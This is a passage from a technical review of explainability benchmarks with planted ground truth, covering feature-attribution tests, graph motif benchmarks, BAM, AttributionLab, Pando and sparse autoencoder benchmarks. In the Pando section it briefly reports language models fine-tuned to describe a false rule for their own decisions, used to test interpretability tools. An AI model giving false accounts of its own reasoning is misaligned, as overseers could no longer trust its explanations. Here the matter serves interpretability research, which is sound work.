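|W_cj(xⱼ − meanⱼ)| / Σₗ |W_cl(xₗ − meanₗ)|

The proposed method multiplies the gradient g by a matrix M that keeps only the main directions in which gradients vary across the training data. It then multiplies by the distance from the mean:

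(xⱼ − meanⱼ)(gM)ⱼ

The method and the ground truth therefore both take the form of contributions. That match can't explain the method's lead over integrated gradients, SHAP and input-times-gradient, because those three also return contributions on this task. The method differs from them in its matrix, which removes noise from the gradient.

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 precision | Share of importance given to noise variables |
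|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |

Katakam did not test a plain gradient, so the benchmark can't directly show how well weights score against a contribution truth. LIME may be the closest substitute, because its scores are local slopes if it ran without binning the variables, as the paper's description suggests. It ranks first on top-5 precision and a close second on rank correlation.

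Those two scores depend much less on the form of the truth than they seem to. The 15 noise variables all have a true importance of zero, but a method applied to a trained network will give them slightly different scores. In an illustrative calculation, these differences alone limit the method's rank correlation to about 0.76. A method that ranked the five real variables above the noise but in reverse order would still reach 0.72, higher than any method in the table. The benchmark mostly measures how well a method separates real variables from noise.

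Top-5 precision may even favour weights. Suppose a real variable has a slope of 1 but is only 0.05 above its mean, while a noise variable has a slope of 0.1 and is 2 above its mean. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so a contribution method ranks the noise variable higher, while a gradient ranks them correctly. Testing the plain gradient, and the filtered gradient without the final multiplication, would show how much each part of AGOP-IxG helps.

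The benchmark's two nonlinear tasks define the true contribution as the local slope times the input, whereas integrated gradients measures the change along the whole path from the baseline. For a term x² at x = 3, with a baseline of zero, the first gives 18 and the second gives 9. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients still have almost identical rank correlations on both tasks (0.400 and 0.403 on one, 0.431 and 0.432 on the other), although the benchmark's definition should favour input-times-gradient, so the choice of definition seems to matter little here.

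### The blame problem

When an explanation gets a low score, it can be impossible to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the "blame problem". In one of his examples, LIME marks a bird's body as important in a photograph, but the classifier still labels the image as a bird after the body is removed. LIME may be wrong, or the classifier may be behaving oddly on an image unlike its training data.

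Planted data can cause the same confusion. Akhavan Rahnama trained a network on clusters generated by OpenXAI's method, in which each cluster has its own list of important variables. For one cluster, the list left out a variable that the network's nearest decision boundary depended on. An explanation that correctly reported this variable would have received a lower score.

His preferred solution is to read the truth from a model simple enough to understand, such as a logistic regression. Building a model by hand serves a similar purpose. Either way, the model cannot have learned something other than the truth, but that truth may still be the wrong standard. On HELOC, input-times-gradient returns wⱼxⱼ exactly, apart from one positive factor per sample. It has no estimation error and the model is fully known, so its rank correlation of only 0.291 comes entirely from defining the truth as a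 weight.

AGOP-IxG's linear task has a subtler fault in its ground truth. Each sample's label is the class with the highest score, so only differences between the classes' scores matter. A variable with a weight of 1.5 in all three classes would shift every score equally and never affect a label, yet the benchmark would count it as important. Adding the same number to a variable's weight in every class changes the ground truth without changing the data, so no network could learn which weights the designer chose. In the reported run, AGOP-IxG's matrix kept only two main directions on this task, as one would expect if the network had learned the differences between three classes.

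Katakam guards against one form of the blame problem by excluding misclassified samples, where the network may have relied on the wrong variables. But a network can classify every sample correctly without matching the planted weights, so this exclusion doesn't help here.

Designers could detect such faults by scoring exact answers as if they were methods. For a linear model, they can calculate exactly the weights, the contributions relative to the mean and the contributions relative to zero. If one of these scores badly, the shortfall measures the effect of the benchmark's convention and shouldn't be counted against real methods that estimate the same quantity.

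### The question behind each score

The best defence of having several ground truths is that each suits a different question. The table uses the earlier two-variable model, assuming standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 and a reference case with values 2.8 and 3.

| Question | True score | Values | Top variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the output change per unit of this variable? | wⱼ | 3, 1 | first |
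| Which variable moves the output most across all samples? | size of wⱼ × standard deviation | 0.6, 2 | second |
| Why does this output differ from the average? | wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) | 0.3, 2 | second |
| How do the variables add up to this output? | wⱼxⱼ | 6.3, 3 | first |
| Why does this output differ from the reference case? | wⱼ(xⱼ − referenceⱼ) | −2.1, 0 | first |

A rejected loan applicant might reasonably ask why the score was below average, how it compares with the score of someone the bank approved, or what to change. Answering the first question requires contributions measured from the mean, and answering the second requires contributions measured from the approved applicant. Weights are more useful for the third, although the applicant also needs to know how far each variable can realistically move.

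Comparisons are therefore most informative between methods that estimate the same quantity. On HELOC, LIME and the gradient both estimate slopes, so the gap between LIME's rank correlation of 0.946 and a perfect 1 reflects error in its estimates. SHAP's 0.291 is almost the same as the score for exact contributions from zero, so it reveals very little about how accurately SHAP estimates contributions.

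## Whether the trained model uses the planted feature

Planting a cue in the data does not make a model rely on it. If several cues predict the label equally well, a network may learn only one of them, which can cause Akhavan Rahnama's blame problem. Benchmarks such as SynthSAEBench avoid this problem because their generators produce the activation vectors directly, without training a model on the planted data.

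### The house and the triangle inside it

The problem is easiest to see in benchmarks for graph neural networks, which classify nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges between nodes. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual test, in which each graph contains a small pattern, or motif, that determines the label. An explainer gives every node or edge an importance score, and the benchmark compares the highest-scoring parts with the motif.

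BA-Shapes, a common benchmark of this kind, attaches 80 "houses" to a base graph of 300 nodes. Each house is a triangle on top of a square, with five nodes and six edges. The network must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. The benchmark treats the whole house as the correct explanation.

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested a trained network's predictions for left shoulder nodes when it was shown the full house, only the triangle or only the square. In each case, the network nearly always predicted the right label, with about the same certainty. An explainer that returned exactly the triangle would find three of the house's six edges, for a recall of 0.5. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, had an average recall of 0.51 on shoulder nodes. That score could mean that GNNExplainer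 missed half of what the network uses, or that the network uses only half of the house.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a motif search, which tests several candidate motifs on the trained network and uses as ground truth the one that gives the most accurate and certain predictions. This ties the ground truth to the model, but it shows only that the motif is sufficient for a correct prediction. A network that gets the right answer from a triangle alone may still use a square when both are present. A triangle alone is also unlike anything in the network's training data.

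### Several valid explanations

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) calls the house problem "redundant evidence". It also describes other ways a planted ground truth can mislead, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises. A network might predict class 0 by default and detect only the class 1 motif, so the class 0 motif plays no part in its decisions. The network might have learned the task badly. The ground truth might be so easy to guess that an explainer scores well by highlighting the nearest neighbours, without examining the network. Faber and colleagues introduced three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, that are meant to avoid these faults.

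Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built similar remedies into a library called GraphXAI. When several explanations are valid, its accuracy score compares the explainer's answer with each and keeps the best match:

score = maximum over valid explanations of (parts in both) / (parts in either)

This can change which explainer wins. In an invented example, explainer A returns the triangle, and explainer B returns the house without one edge of the square. If only the house is valid, B wins by 0.83 to 0.50. If the triangle is valid too, A wins by 1.00 to 0.83. But the rule is lenient, because A would still score 1.00 if the network used only the square.

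Agarwal, Queen and colleagues tested eight explainers. SubgraphX was the most accurate on average, and GradCAM came second. All the averages come from data with the remedies in place, so they don't show whether the remedies changed the ranking.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates an example graph for each class and measures how confidently the network assigns the graph to that class, so it doesn't have to choose a ground truth. But a network can confidently classify a graph unlike any it was trained on, so a high score doesn't show which features the network uses on ordinary graphs.

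#### A reversal on the same networks

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second valid rule in three motif benchmarks. In one of them, BA2Motif, graphs in one class contain a house and graphs in the other contain a ring of five nodes. The house has one more edge than the ring, so the average number of edges per node (the average degree) is always 2.08 in graphs with a house and 2 in graphs with a ring, which also separates the classes perfectly. Under this second rule, the important nodes are those with more than three edges.

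The same explanations were scored against both ground truths using AUROC. The table compares integrated gradients with CAM, which computes each node's contribution to the output, on two types of network that classified every graph correctly.

| Benchmark | Network | Motif as truth: integrated gradients, CAM | Degree as truth: integrated gradients, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GIN | 1.000, 0.911 | 0.412, 0.812 |
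| BA2Motif | GC | 0.893, 0.843 | 0.958, 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863, 0.954 | 1.000, 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GC | 0.904, 1.000 | 0.952, 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834, 0.903 | 1.000, 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.823, 0.953 | 1.000, 0.900 |

The winner changes in all six rows, although the differences in the second row are small. A third type of network, GESN, scored at least 0.987 with both explainers when degree was the ground truth and at most 0.808 when the motif was. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule while GIN and GC learned the motifs.

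This inference relies on the explainers that the benchmark is supposed to test. On BA2grid, integrated gradients matches the degree rule perfectly for GIN, while CAM fits the motif better, so the two explainers support different conclusions about what the network learned. The paper suggests that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes when the nodes themselves carry no information. A more direct test would make the degree and motif rules conflict. Adding one edge to the base of a BA2Motif graph with a ring would raise its average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. If the network then changed its prediction, it would probably be using degree.

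### Three ways to control what the model uses

Other designers have tried to control the model as well as the data.

| Benchmark | Method | What the designer knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | train pairs of models on the same images with different labels | which model relies more on a cue | how much either model relies on it |
| AttributionLab | set every weight by hand | exactly how the model computes its answer | whether trained models behave similarly |
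| Pando | fine-tune a known rule into a language model and check its answers | which fields determine the answers | how the model represents the rule |

#### BAM

To build BAM, Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, in every combination (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019). They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, and raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the object more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

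The checks matter because a model's reliance on a planted feature doesn't always follow the benchmark's design. Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain the dog, the less it reveals about the scene. But the ten networks showed only roughly two levels of reliance on it. Removing the dog from images of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points for networks trained with the dog in one to six classes, and by no more than 2 points for the rest.

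BAM has three scores, and they rank attribution methods differently:

- **Contrast between models:** how much more importance a method gives the object in the object network than in the scene network. The best methods were GradCAM and TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a whole concept.
- **Contrast between images:** how often a method gives the object less importance than the patch of scene it covers, when explaining the scene network. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best.
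- **Stability:** how often the importance of an area stays within 10% after the researchers add a dog-like patch that barely affects the output. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best again, while most other methods gave the patch much more importance in over 80% of images.

The plain gradient did well on the last two scores but poorly on the first.

#### AttributionLab

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) began by training a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It also did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. This shows that a network may ignore a planted cue, but an experiment with two training images can't show how often this happens.

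They then built a network by hand to identify which of four colours covers the most pixels in an image. It detects each colour exactly, counts the pixels and converts the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the answer and has a value of 1 in the true mask. Each pixel of a rival colour counts against the answer (−1), and the dark grey background has no effect (0).

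Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. To imitate this, the group added connections that disturb the output whenever a pixel is neither one of the four target colours nor the background grey.

### Masks and perturbation tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues scored eight attribution methods on this network in several ways. F1 compares the positive attributions with the mask of the winning colour. The insertion test adds pixels to a black image in order of importance and tracks how quickly the probability of the winning colour rises. The deletion test blackens the most important pixels first and tracks how quickly that probability falls. The table gives each method's rank.

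| Method | F1 against the mask | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| ExPerturb | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GradCAM | 8 | 4 | 6 |

LIME ranks first by F1 and integrated gradients ranks seventh, but integrated gradients ranks first on both perturbation tests, insertion and deletion. The paper reports rank correlations with F1 of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Recalculating them from the printed ranks gives −0.36 and −0.19, so the rankings may disagree more than the paper reports.

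#### Why both can be right

The mask describes the effect of changing a pixel to the grey background, but the tests turn it black, which triggers the disturbing connections. In an invented example, an image has one red pixel and one background pixel, and the output starts at 1.

| Change | Output after changing the red pixel | Output after changing the background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| To grey | 0 | 1 |
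| To black | 0 | −2 |

The mask correctly marks only the red pixel as important. But blackening the background pixel has a larger effect than blackening the red one, so the deletion test gives a higher score to a method that ranks the background pixel first.

According to the paper's main text, integrated gradients also used a black baseline, so it measured nearly the same change as the tests. An appendix lists the true background as the baseline, but the method's low F1 rank fits black better. The method failed the paper's F1 threshold of 0.5 with a black baseline and passed with the true grey background. Much of its poor F1 rank seems to come from the baseline rather than the method.

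F1 also depends on the size of the attribution values, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. Suppose ten pixels matter equally, and a method gives one of them a score of 1, the other nine 0.1 and everything else 0. The order is perfect, but the recall is (1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.19 and the F1 is 0.32. The mask for the winning colour also treats rival colours and background alike, whereas a method scores better on a perturbation test if it separates them, because removing a rival pixel raises the model's confidence in its answer.

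LIME has an advantage when the mask is the ground truth, because it gives every pixel in a segment the same score and the mask gives every pixel of the winning colour the same value. But LIME fell below the 0.5 threshold with one of the three segmentation methods the group tried.

When the group removed the disturbance from unfamiliar colours, the reported correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. LIME stayed first by F1, and integrated gradients moved up to fourth. But the F1 in that comparison used a mask of both winning and rival colours, so removing the disturbance may not explain the whole change.

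In a simpler task, where the network counts white pixels on a black background, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98. Black is the correct replacement there, but the adapted test's design also partly guarantees the agreement, because it counts a step as successful exactly when the changed pixel was white.

The mask shows which pixels the colour counter uses more accurately than the perturbation test does, but the test better predicts how the counter's output would change if a camera fault blackened some of those pixels.

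#### Retraining after removal

Graph benchmarks show the same conflict. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) scored the planted truth as if it were an explainer, by checking whether the network's output stayed the same when it was given only the selected edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planted truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known truth except one. Random edges scored best on BA2Motif, and on another dataset the best score came from inverting the planted truth, so that the least important edges were marked as the most important.

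To fix this, they remove the highest-ranked edges, fine-tune the network on the reduced graphs and measure how much accuracy it loses. This test ranked GNNExplainer above gradient-based methods, whereas in GraphXAI the gradient-based methods came just behind SubgraphX. Yang and Kim object to retraining in general because it produces a different model from the one being explained. If the original network used only the triangle, the fine-tuned one could switch to the square and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation would look worthless. The score therefore measures whether the remaining edges still predict the label, which is closer to association than to influence.

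Tests that leave the network unchanged also have weaknesses. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that graph networks designed to explain themselves can be highly accurate while giving explanations unrelated to how they make their predictions, and that most faithfulness tests can miss such explanations.

### A rule fine-tuned into a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B to follow randomly generated decision trees. Each tree answers yes or no using one to four of ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. The researchers kept only models that answered more than 95% of validation cases correctly. For example, a balanced four-field tree has 16 paths, so a model that got one path wrong would be about 94% accurate and fail this check.

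The check shows that the model's answers follow the planted rule, but not how the model computes them. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model contains an explicit tree.

The interpretability tools were compared by giving GPT-5.1 ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output, and asking it to write down the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives results for models not trained to explain themselves. Field F1 measures whether the written rule names the right fields.

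| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy on new cases | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP, a modified form of gradient | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens, which reads likely next words from each layer | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

RelP and the gradient helped, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Which method came first depended on how the designers trained the models to describe their rules. The model's own explanation beat RelP by 81.8% to 79.4% when they trained models to explain their rules truthfully, but RelP won by 78.7% to 73.1% when they trained models to describe a false rule.

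#### Predictions and the attributions themselves

Accuracy on new cases understates how well a tool identifies the important fields. For four-field trees, RelP raised accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points over no tool, but field F1 by 22.7 points. A correct prediction requires more than the right fields, because a four-field tree contains 15 tests, each with its own threshold or category. Both scores also depend on how well GPT-5.1 uses the tool's output.

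Zhong and colleagues scored some of the tools' importance values directly, using five fields in 80 models of car purchases. They measured how much of the variation in these values depended on whether a field was in the rule, after accounting for which field it was and its value. The share was 56% for RelP and 19% for the gradient, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and the SAE methods. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field it was.

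The way the direct score is calculated may put SAEs at a disadvantage. It turns SAE activations into field scores by adding up the activations of latents whose written descriptions mention the field, so a latent that tracks the decision under a different description doesn't count. The SAEs also came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained before this fine-tuning, and may have no latents for the new rules. The experiment is good evidence that ready-made SAEs with automatic descriptions don't reveal these rules, but it doesn't test SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models.

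## Whether a synthetic ranking carries over to real models

Pando plants its rule in a real language model. SynthSAEBench and most other SAE benchmarks use artificial vectors throughout, so their rankings help someone choose an SAE for a language model only if the same methods would win on real models.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Written out in steps, their argument is:

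1. Every sample in the benchmark is a sparse sum of fixed directions, because the generator builds it that way.
2. Researchers designed SAEs for exactly this kind of data.
3. Real activations are at least as difficult.
4. An SAE that fails on the benchmark therefore has little hope on a real model.

The claim that real activations are at least as difficult as synthetic ones is the weak point. They probably are in some ways, since a language model may represent some concepts nonlinearly. But the synthetic data may be harder in other ways. For example, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature is typically about 0.16 in the generator, whereas it would be only 0.11 for a million random features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

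A method can do badly on a synthetic benchmark because the benchmark plants structure that real models lack. Matching Pursuit does badly on SynthSAEBench partly because every feature overlaps slightly with every other. If a real model confined overlap to small groups of features, Matching Pursuit might do well there despite doing badly on the benchmark.

Even if the argument is sound, it only sets an upper limit on how well each method can do, which isn't enough to rank them. Suppose that no method can score higher on a real model than on the benchmark, and that methods A and B score 0.9 and 0.7 on the benchmark. On a real model, A could still score 0.5 and B 0.6. The argument can therefore justify dropping a method that does badly on the benchmark, but not preferring the one that scores highest.

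### Five patterns from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support a stronger claim by listing five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models and that also appear on SynthSAEBench. Two of the patterns concern SAEBench, a collection of tests for such SAEs introduced by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025).

1. Matryoshka does well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
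2. Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on SAEBench.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than classifiers trained with labels.
4. Raising an SAE's L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

They conclude that "performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to results on real LLM SAEs".

A pattern is weaker evidence that a benchmark is realistic if unrealistic generators often produce it too. Suppose a pattern always appears on realistic data. If it also appears with 90% of unrealistic generators, seeing it raises the odds that the benchmark is realistic by a factor of only 1.1. If it appears with 30%, the factor is 3.3. These percentages are invented, but the probing gap and the precision-recall trade-off are probably close to the first case, because classifiers with labels usually beat methods without them, and a detector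 that fires more often usually finds more true cases and raises more false alarms.

Whether BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally depends heavily on training, since JumpReLU was clearly ahead in the rerun by Korznikov and colleagues and among the SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues retuned.

The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative because they are less obvious and because Matryoshka had no such lead on independent features. But both patterns were known before the benchmark existed. A harder test would be to predict a new ranking on planted data and check it on a language model. Xiao and Wilson tried something similar for the choice of coordinates, and their forecasts succeeded on new planted data but not on new language models.

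The evidence for these two patterns is also somewhat circular, because it comes from SAEBench, and Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench scores to trust.

### The authors' replies and ablations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to plant, and they present the benchmark as a complement to tests on language models. They suggest using it to develop and diagnose methods quickly, then confirming promising results on a suite such as SAEBench.

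SynthSAEBench also responds to the idea that SAEs do badly on language models only because features there aren't linear. The benchmark's features are linear and SAEs still make mistakes, which the paper attributes to the SAEs and their training. This result shows that SAEs have faults of their own, but not that those faults cause the failures on language models, where the linear assumption might also be wrong.

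Some settings do match a real model, such as the average length of a sample and its standard deviation, which are 28 and 5, as in one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The number of features and how they depend on one another can't be inferred from length, so the main evidence that these unknown settings don't matter comes from the ablations. Besides changing dimensions, frequencies, strengths and tree depth, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the random correlations between features from zero to two and a half times their standard strength. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1. Changing the number of underlying correlation patterns from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

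The overall ranking mostly held, which is reassuring about small changes to the design. But each test changed only one property from its standard value, and widening the spread of strengths still put the L1 SAE first on MCC.

### The gap between SAEs and supervised probes

The probing gap also shows how much room SAEs have to improve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using 2 million samples with the true labels, and chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 on separate samples. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

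A probe of this kind takes one weighted sum of the sample and compares it with a threshold. A JumpReLU latent fires by the same rule, so it could in principle detect features as well as the probes do. The gap therefore comes mostly from what the SAEs learn rather than from limits on what their encoders can compute. Labels may not be essential. BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.970 without them, although it had four times as many latents and its data lacked parent scaling.

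On language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether SAEs help probing when data are scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are noisy or the test data differ from the training data. As Chanin summarises the results, probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression. The cause may differ from that on SynthSAEBench, where the labels are exactly the planted features. A human concept may not match any single feature of a language model, so an SAE that had learned the model's true features perfectly could still lose to a probe on human labels.

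### Judging real-model scores with planted truth

If a synthetic ranking needs confirmation on a language model, the scores used there must be trustworthy. Chanin tested this in May 2026 by recreating three SAEBench scores on SynthSAEBench, with planted features in place of human concepts:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on the few latents that best predict a concept and reports its accuracy.
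- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** is the removal test described earlier.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as "doctor" and "male". It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin ranked 35 trained SAEs by each of these scores and by the ground truth, then compared the rankings. The table gives the rank correlations for the 4,096 most frequent features.

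| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The choice between MCC and F1 matters for sparse probing as well as for TPP. With 16 latents, sparse probing tracks MCC moderately well for single features but doesn't track F1 at all, because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and so ignore weak, mistaken firings that lower F1. Chanin accepts agreement with either measure, so a score can pass even if it doesn't track the other.

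Sparse probing also does little to distinguish good SAEs from one another. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The case against SCR holds whether MCC or F1 is the ground truth. The perfect oracle scores 1 on both, but at the standard setting of 10 latents, its SCR was lower than that of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin also found that SCR's correlation with MCC varied from +0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the benchmark. This is weaker evidence because each version had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

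Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR, based partly on artificial data and partly on a language model, where these were the two scores that fell during training. The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Planted vectors can't test the scores that need real text or a working language model, such as auto-interpretability.

Real-model scores also rank similar SAEs differently from one another. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka on Gemma-2-2B, three times each, and found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The average rank correlation between scores that weren't mostly noise was +0.08, compared with +0.44 for a more varied set of SAEs. When methods differ only slightly, a synthetic benchmark may have no stable real-model ranking to match.

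### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested real-model scores differently, by restricting how part of an SAE could learn. Their frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions while the encoder trains. Their frozen encoder keeps its random weights while the thresholds and the decoder train. Their soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

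They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and evaluated them on reconstruction, sparse probing and RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without affecting others. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, with probes that use one latent.

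| SAE | Gemma, layer 12: explained variance | Probing | RAVEL | Llama, layer 16: explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

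The claim in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, although the gaps are often small. They cite 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on both scores. Across both models, two Gemma layers and two SAE variants, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

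The frozen decoder is also a weak control for probing, which uses only the latents' activations. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, its probing accuracy hardly changed (0.858 to 0.857), while its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Freezing the encoder is a better test of probing, and on Gemma it reduced accuracy more than freezing the decoder did.

The soft-frozen SAE's success doesn't show that random directions are enough, because its decoder can still learn a good deal about a model's features. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. These illustrative calculations are not in the paper. The results under a stricter limit of 0.95 cast more doubt on the scores, because that limit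 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, yet probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681.

The scores can still show when an SAE has learned nothing. Chanin gave an SAE random weights throughout and adjusted its threshold to keep the L0 the same. This SAE had a probing accuracy of 0.744 and a RAVEL score of 0.291, both far below the trained SAE's. But a probing accuracy of 0.744 could look good to someone with no trained SAE to compare it with.

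Randomising the language model instead of the SAE gives another reason for caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often get auto-interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later version, they concluded only that current scores can't establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the later conclusion better, because a score that barely separates trained SAEs from partly random ones can't show that the trained ones failed.

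The claim that TopK's lead disappears on real activations is also weaker because Korznikov and colleagues compared TopK only with frozen versions of itself, not with BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

### A synthetic winner on Gemma

BeFOND provides a more direct test. After it won on SynthSAEBench, Vafaii and colleagues trained it and several other methods on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.789 on single-latent probing accuracy, compared with 0.774 for Matryoshka, and 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. Both gaps are much larger than 0.004, the smallest difference between single evaluations that Chanin considers reliable on these scores.

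The rest of the ranking carried over less well. BatchTopK had the best RAVEL score of the conventional SAEs trained on the same data, although Matryoshka had beaten it on SynthSAEBench with the original training recipes. BeFOND's lead was also smaller when probes could use five latents, and rankings by other probing measures changed with width.

This is good evidence that one large synthetic lead carried over, but the short training run may favour BeFOND, which learns quickly, and the comparison included no frozen baselines. Comparing BeFOND with a version that has fixed random directions would show how much of its RAVEL score comes from the features it learned and how much from its way of choosing latents.

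### Claiming only the orderings that survive

A benchmark designer can't remove the need for conventions but can check which results depend on them:

1. Fix the purpose, such as finding latents that detect individual features.
2. Before looking at the results, list every score and setting that would be defensible for that purpose.
3. Drop any score that ranks a random SAE above a trained one without good reason, or a trained SAE above the perfect oracle.
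4. Score every method under every remaining convention, and treat differences no larger than the variation between runs as ties.
5. Report how well the rankings agree, and claim only the orderings that hold under all of them.

As a small example, the table ranks five SAE variants by four scores at L0 values of 25 and 20, using Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results.

| SAE variant | F1, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | MCC, L0 25 | MCC, L0 20 | Uniqueness, both | Explained variance, both |
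|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| BatchTopK | 2= | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | 2= | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Matching Pursuit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Explained variance is unsuitable because it measures reconstruction. Uniqueness fails the check on random SAEs because, by an illustrative calculation, 4,096 random directions would score about 0.88, higher than Matching Pursuit's 0.83 at an L0 of 25. The remaining metrics are F1 and MCC, each at two L0 values.

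One measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

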